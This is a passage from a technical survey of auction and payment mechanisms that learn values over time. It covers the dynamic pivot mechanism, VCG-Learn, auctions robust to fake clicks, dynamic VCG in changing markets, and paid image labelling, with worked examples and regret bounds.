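Such reports cannot be ex-post truthful if they affect the advertiser's own later showings. In an example with two rounds, the new shop's results can differ between rounds. The shop is shown in round 1, and it is shown in round 2 only if it reports a 1. It pays a total of p if it reports a 1 and q if it reports a 0.

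- Suppose the results would be 0 and then 1. An honest shop misses a round worth 1, so p must exceed q by at least 1 to deter a false report.
- Suppose the results would be 1 and then 0. An honest shop wins a worthless round, so p must be no higher than q, or the shop would report a 0.

No prices meet both conditions. Basing the payment on another report after round 2 doesn't help, because the shop would give whichever report costs it less. As with several ads per advertiser, the conflict arises even if the auctioneer can see the whole table. So a mechanism can at most make honesty the advertiser's best strategy on average over future results.

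### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Economists have a well-developed theory of auctions in which the participants know the odds of what they will learn. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extended the VCG auction to this case. There are infinitely many rounds, and a payoff one round later counts δ < 1 times as much. In every round, each advertiser reports its private state, which is everything it has learned so far about its value, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximizes expected discounted welfare.

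Write W(θ) for this maximum when the advertisers' states are θ, and W₋ᵢ(θ) for the maximum without advertiser i. If the auctioneer chooses allocation a, advertiser i pays

p_i = W₋ᵢ(θ) − [ Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a) + δ · E W₋ᵢ(θ′) ],

where v_j(a) is advertiser j's value in this round and θ′ stands for the states in the next round. The first term is what the others could expect if i left now. The bracket is what they can expect if i takes part in this round and then leaves. The payment is the loss that i causes the others by staying one more round, so it is never negative.

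If advertiser i is honest from now on, its expected profit is W(θ) − W₋ᵢ(θ), its contribution to welfare. Suppose it lies in this round only, and the lie leads to allocation a. Its value now, minus the payment, plus its contribution from the next round on, adds up to

Σ_j v_j(a) + δ · E W(θ′) − W₋ᵢ(θ),

where the sum now includes i. The first two terms are the welfare from choosing a and then continuing in the best way, which cannot exceed W(θ). A single lie therefore never pays, and a standard argument extends this to any series of lies.

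With one slot, showing i's ad reveals nothing about the other ads, so the formula reduces to charging the winner (1 − δ) · W₋ᵢ(θ) and the losers nothing.

In the example with the two shops, let δ = 0.9. The auctioneer picks the winner by computing a score for each ad from that ad's record alone. The score is the highest discounted average value per round that the auctioneer can get by showing the ad and choosing when to stop. For the new ad, the best rule is to stop after one showing if the ad proves worthless and otherwise to keep showing it forever. This yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.0 over 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 discounted rounds, for a score of 0.87. The established ad's score is 0.50, so the new shop gets the slot. It pays 0.50 for a showing worth only 0.40 on average, because a good result would let it keep winning at that price.

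The price can also exceed what any rival expects from the next showing. Suppose a third shop joins with an ad that is certain to be worth 0.90. It wins, and its price depends on what the other two shops could achieve without it. They could test the newer of their two ads and fall back on the established one if the test goes badly, a strategy worth 0.67 per round. The third shop therefore pays 0.67, although its rivals expect only 0.50 and 0.40 from the next showing.

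Bergemann and Välimäki call their mechanism periodic ex-post truthful. In each round, an advertiser does best by reporting honestly, even if it knows every other advertiser's current state, provided the others also report honestly. However, honesty is best only on average over future outcomes. The new shop has a 60% chance of paying 0.50 for nothing, in which case reporting a lower state would have been better, so the mechanism is not ex-post truthful with respect to clicks. Unlike the 2009 and 2010 mechanisms, it is also not truthful when the other advertisers' reports are arbitrary.

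The auctioneer must know how likely each future state is, given the current state and the allocation. In the example, it has to know that one showing reveals the new ad's value. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that all participants share this knowledge and a common prior. The auctioneer must also find the exact optimum, because the proof depends on W(θ) being the highest achievable welfare. If it chooses a slightly worse allocation, advertisers have a reason to lie to steer it to a better one. With one slot, the scores make the optimum manageable to compute. In general, the auctioneer has to plan over every combination of states, and ten advertisers with 100 possible states each together have 10²⁰ combinations.

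*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) studies a more general setting in which money must also stay within the group. It starts from a mechanism that pays each participant the total value that all the others receive. Everyone's profit then equals total welfare, so nobody gains by misleading the planner. This mechanism is ex-post truthful in a sense similar to the pivot mechanism, but it is expensive. If a showing is worth 0.90 to the winner of a three-way auction, the auctioneer pays 0.90 to each of the two losers.

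Athey and Segal balance the budget by paying each participant, with money from the others, only the change that its latest report causes in the others' expected future value. If everyone is honest, this change is zero on average. The guarantee is weaker, however, because honesty is now best only on average over the others' information.

### VCG prices without a prior

In computer science, most work on advertisers who learn their own value uses no priors. This includes the 2008 auction of Nazerzadeh and colleagues, in which advertisers report after each showing. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to general allocation problems. One example is a cloud provider whose customers discover what a level of service is worth only by using it. After each round, a participant reports the result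 it got from its allocation, as a number whose average is between 0 and 1.

Their benchmark is the VCG auction with known values, and they measure three kinds of regret against it:

- Welfare regret is the total value lost by choosing worse allocations.
- Each participant's regret is the profit it loses.
- The seller's regret is the profit the seller loses.

The welfare regret equals the sum of the advertisers' and seller's regrets, so it can be zero even when prices are wrong. Suppose the best ad is worth 0.10 per showing and the second-best 0.06, and the auctioneer always shows the best ad but charges 0.07 instead of the VCG price of 0.06. The welfare regret is zero, but the advertiser's regret is 0.01 per round and the seller's is −0.01. To detect both overcharging and undercharging, Kandasamy and colleagues define the VCG regret as the largest of three numbers: n times the welfare regret,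 the advertisers' total regret, and the seller's regret.

They prove that for n participants and T ≥ 128n rounds, every mechanism has a VCG regret of at least

(1/50) · (n − 1)^(4/3) · T^(2/3)

on some instance. With two advertisers and a million rounds, this is 200. The rate is the same as in the 2009 bounds for advertisers who know their values, but the cause is different. The 2009 bounds come from the demand for truthfulness, while this one holds even if everyone reports honestly. To set a VCG price, the auctioneer has to know what would have happened without the winner. After N showings of the runner-up, its estimated value is still off by about 1/√N, which shifts money from one side to the other in every round. The cost of these showings and the pricing errors balance at order T^(2/3), as in the two-phase mechanism of 2009. The 2010 mechanisms avoid this bound because their regret of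 order √T counts only welfare.

VCG-Learn, the mechanism of Kandasamy and colleagues, alternates between free and paid rounds. Each cycle starts with K free rounds, just enough to try every allocation on every participant. With one ad slot, K is the number of advertisers. Cycle q then has about (5/6) · K · √q paid rounds, in which the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest upper confidence bound on welfare and charges estimated VCG prices. Later cycles have more paid rounds, so free rounds become rarer. With two advertisers and one slot, about 18,500 of the first million rounds are free.

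The seller can choose which side bears the uncertainty about prices. With one slot, the winner pays roughly the upper confidence bound on the best rival's value if the mechanism favours the seller, and the lower bound if it favours advertisers. In the latter case the price can be negative, so the seller sometimes pays the winner.

The seller can also learn from the free rounds only, or from all rounds. The guarantees are as follows, up to logarithms:

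| | Learning from free rounds only | Learning from all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from lying for an advertiser who knows its value and bids once | none, whatever the others do | at most order n · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), if the others' reports follow a fixed pattern |
| Gain from lying for an advertiser who reports results | at most order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), whatever the others do | at most order n · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), if the others' reports follow a fixed pattern |
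| Possible loss of an honest advertiser who reports results, with prices that favour advertisers | order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | order √T |

An advertiser's reports follow a fixed pattern if, for each allocation, they come from a distribution that never changes. An honest advertiser meets this condition, as does one who always doubles its results, but one who lies only in the last month of the sale does not.

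An advertiser can gain from lying because it sees results that the auctioneer ignores. Suppose the auctioneer learns only from free rounds, and an advertiser's free rounds happen to go better than its true value would predict. The advertiser then keeps winning at a price above that value. It learns this from its losses in paid rounds, and can report low results in the next free rounds to stop winning.

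Nazerzadeh and colleagues showed that an advertiser's gain from lying becomes negligible compared with the honest profit, but only if all the other advertisers are honest. The version of VCG-Learn that uses only free rounds doesn't need this condition, but its bound is loose. With results between 0 and 1, two advertisers and one slot, the bound allows a gain of about 0.24 per round over a million rounds and about 0.03 per round over a billion.

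Kandasamy and colleagues argue that people will probably be honest if the gain from lying is negligible, especially if they don't know their own values. Babaioff and colleagues had rejected the assumption that people won't lie for a negligible gain in 2009. The point about unknown values has some force, because a shop that can't tell what a click is worth to it will struggle to find a profitable lie.

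None of these guarantees is ex-post in clicks. Even the exact guarantee, for advertisers who know their value, uses the average value of each showing. It holds for every record of past reports, but the winner pays even if the showing gets no click, in which case it would have preferred to lose.

### Fake clicks and learning on both sides

Advertisers can also corrupt the click data, for instance with a bot that clicks their own ads. In 2020, Abernethy, Kumar and colleagues pointed out in *Bridging Truthfulness and Corruption-Robustness in Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* that the usual defence against lying makes this attack easier, because a truthful deterministic mechanism learns from a limited number of test rounds. In the two-phase mechanism of 2009, with two ads and a million rounds, an attacker can make the best ad look worthless by suppressing the clicks in its 15,100 test rounds, 1.5%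 of all rounds. The auctioneer then shows the wrong ad in the 97% of rounds that follow testing. Bandit algorithms that resist such attacks keep adjusting their tests to what they have seen. If bids enter these adjustments, the algorithm is not exploration-separated and loses its truthfulness guarantee.

Abernethy and colleagues combine the two defences by spreading the tests randomly over the whole sale. With K ads and T rounds, each round is a free test with probability about K · log T / T^(1/3). The auctioneer picks the ad for each test at random. An attacker who cannot predict the tests wastes most of the fake clicks on other rounds.

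The auctioneer also splits the test results among several records. The first record gets half of them, the second a quarter, and so on. Later records grow slowly but contain very few fake clicks. If two records give incompatible estimates for an ad, the auctioneer erases that ad's data from the faster-growing record. In non-test rounds, it multiplies each bid by the ad's lowest upper confidence bound across the records, and the highest product wins. For each click, the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

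If an attacker corrupts C rounds, the welfare regret is at most of order

K · T^(2/3) + √(C · T),

up to logarithms and with C counted as at least T^(1/3). Up to T^(1/3) corrupted rounds, or 100 in a million, therefore cost nothing extra, and the loss per round still shrinks to zero as long as C grows more slowly than T. The auctioneer doesn't need to know C. But the tests are frequent. With two ads they take up about 28% of a million rounds and 4% of a billion.

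If advertisers know the average value of a click, this mechanism is ex-post truthful in clicks, and even universally truthful, because a bid affects only the current round and the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid. This holds for every click table, including one with fake clicks, and for every outcome of the coin flips. Only the income from a click is averaged.

The guarantee no longer holds when advertisers have to learn their average value. For this case, Abernethy and colleagues assume confidence bidding, in which each advertiser bids close to its true average value, with a margin of error that shrinks as clicks accumulate. Under this assumption the regret keeps the same order, with a larger constant if advertisers learn less precisely.

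They argue that bidding outside the margin is never better than bidding at its edge, but they don't show that confidence bidding is an advertiser's best plan for the whole sale. Winning a round also brings information, which in the example for the pivot mechanism made it worthwhile for the new shop to pay 0.50 for a showing worth 0.40 on average. An advertiser who plans ahead may therefore bid more than its current estimate, and the mechanism's prices don't account for this.

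Abernethy and colleagues also argue that even an auctioneer who knows all click rates must give advertisers on the order of T^(2/3) test rounds to learn their values. If advertisers already know their values and one ad leads clearly, they say, the revenue loss can be kept to an amount that barely grows with T. This claim is hard to reconcile with their own analysis of revenue. The price per click depends on the ratio of two click rates, so an auctioneer who stops testing as soon as the best ad is clear will keep charging slightly wrong prices. The claim is more plausible for welfare, where identifying the best ad is enough.

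### A market that changes as it runs

The mechanisms of Kandasamy and colleagues and of Abernethy and colleagues assume that average values stay the same. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) lets the market move between a finite number of states, such as high and low demand. The values depend on the state, and the allocation influences which state comes next. For instance, showing the same ad too often might bore users. Neither the auctioneer nor the bidders know the values or the probabilities of moving between states. After each round, every bidder reports its result.

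The goal is to maximize long-run average welfare per round. If everything were known, each bidder would pay the VCG price for this setting, which is the amount by which its presence lowers the others' long-run average welfare. Honesty would then be exactly optimal whatever the others bid.

To approximate this, the auctioneer works in episodes of increasing length. It keeps one allocation policy and one set of prices for a whole episode, because a new policy changes how often each state occurs and the market needs time to settle. The first rounds of each episode are free, since their results mean little. Setting prices is the hardest part, because the auctioneer has to estimate, for each bidder, how the market would behave under the policy that is best without that bidder, a policy it never runs. It can do this only because it tries every allocation in every state with a frequency of at least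 δ.

Leon and Etesami call a mechanism approximately truthful if a bidder's expected gain from lying, divided by the number of rounds T, does not stay above zero as T grows. The total gain can still grow, but they prove that it is at most of order T^(2/3) with high probability. The guarantee requires the other bidders to follow fixed patterns, as VCG-Learn's does when it uses all rounds. Like VCG-Learn, the mechanism is not ex-post truthful in clicks, because the gain is averaged over the market's random path and all results.

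Their regret bounds for welfare, bidders and seller are of order

ε · T + δ^(−1/3) · T^(2/3),

where ε is the welfare per round that the forced trials may cost. They choose ε of order T^(−1/3) and conclude that regret is of order T^(2/3). This treats δ as a constant. If some allocation is clearly inferior, trying it with frequency δ costs a fixed multiple of δ per round, so δ has to shrink along with ε. With their choice of ε the bound is then T^(7/9), and the best choice, ε of order T^(−1/4), gives T^(3/4).

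### Paying for honest observations

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of market, in which a principal pays several workers to label images and must learn how much to pay them. Looking at an image costs a worker c. The principal usually doesn't know the correct label, so it pays each worker according to whether their label matches another worker's.

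Suppose half the images show cats and half show tigers, each worker is right 90% of the time, and c = 0.1. Two workers then see the same animal in 82% of cases. If a match earns 1 and a mismatch costs 1, an honest worker makes 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.54 on average. One who guesses without looking makes 0, and one who looks and lies makes −0.74.

These payments are far higher than necessary. With stakes of 5/32 instead of 1, an honest worker earns exactly its cost of 0.1. But this works only if the principal is right about the workers' skill. If the workers are right only 80% of the time, the average payment falls to 0.056, which is less than the cost of looking. With stakes of 1, honesty remains best as long as both workers have the same accuracy of at least about 66%.

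Han and colleagues therefore start with high payments and lower them as the principal learns how often the workers' reports match, keeping a safety margin at every stage to cover the remaining uncertainty. The first estimates come from a warm-up phase in which the principal buys correct labels and pays workers for matching them. In a simulation with three workers and a million images, the warm-up took roughly 100,000 images at 3 per label, or about 300,000 in total, compared with 900,000 for the cost of all the workers' effort.

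Han and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − ε, honesty is exactly the best choice for every worker in every round, provided the others are honest. This is close to Devanur and Kakade's truthfulness with a small error probability, though Han and colleagues don't use the term "approximately truthful". In 1,000 simulated runs with all workers honest, they found no round in which a lie or a lazy guess would have paid better on average.

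A similar distinction applies here, although there are no clicks. Honest reporting earns a worker the most on average over what the colleague might have seen. But if the colleague has mistaken a cat for a tiger, a worker who also reports a tiger earns more than one who honestly reports a cat, so the mechanism is not ex-post truthful.

For N workers and T images, the excess payment is of order N√T, up to logarithms, and Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism with this guarantee can do better. The mechanism avoids the T^(2/3) rate because every worker reports on every image whatever the payments are, so the principal can collect the data it needs to set prices without giving up value.

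The result also requires workers to care only about the current image. The principal estimates the matching rates from past reports, so a worker who plans ahead might mislabel images now to raise their later payments.
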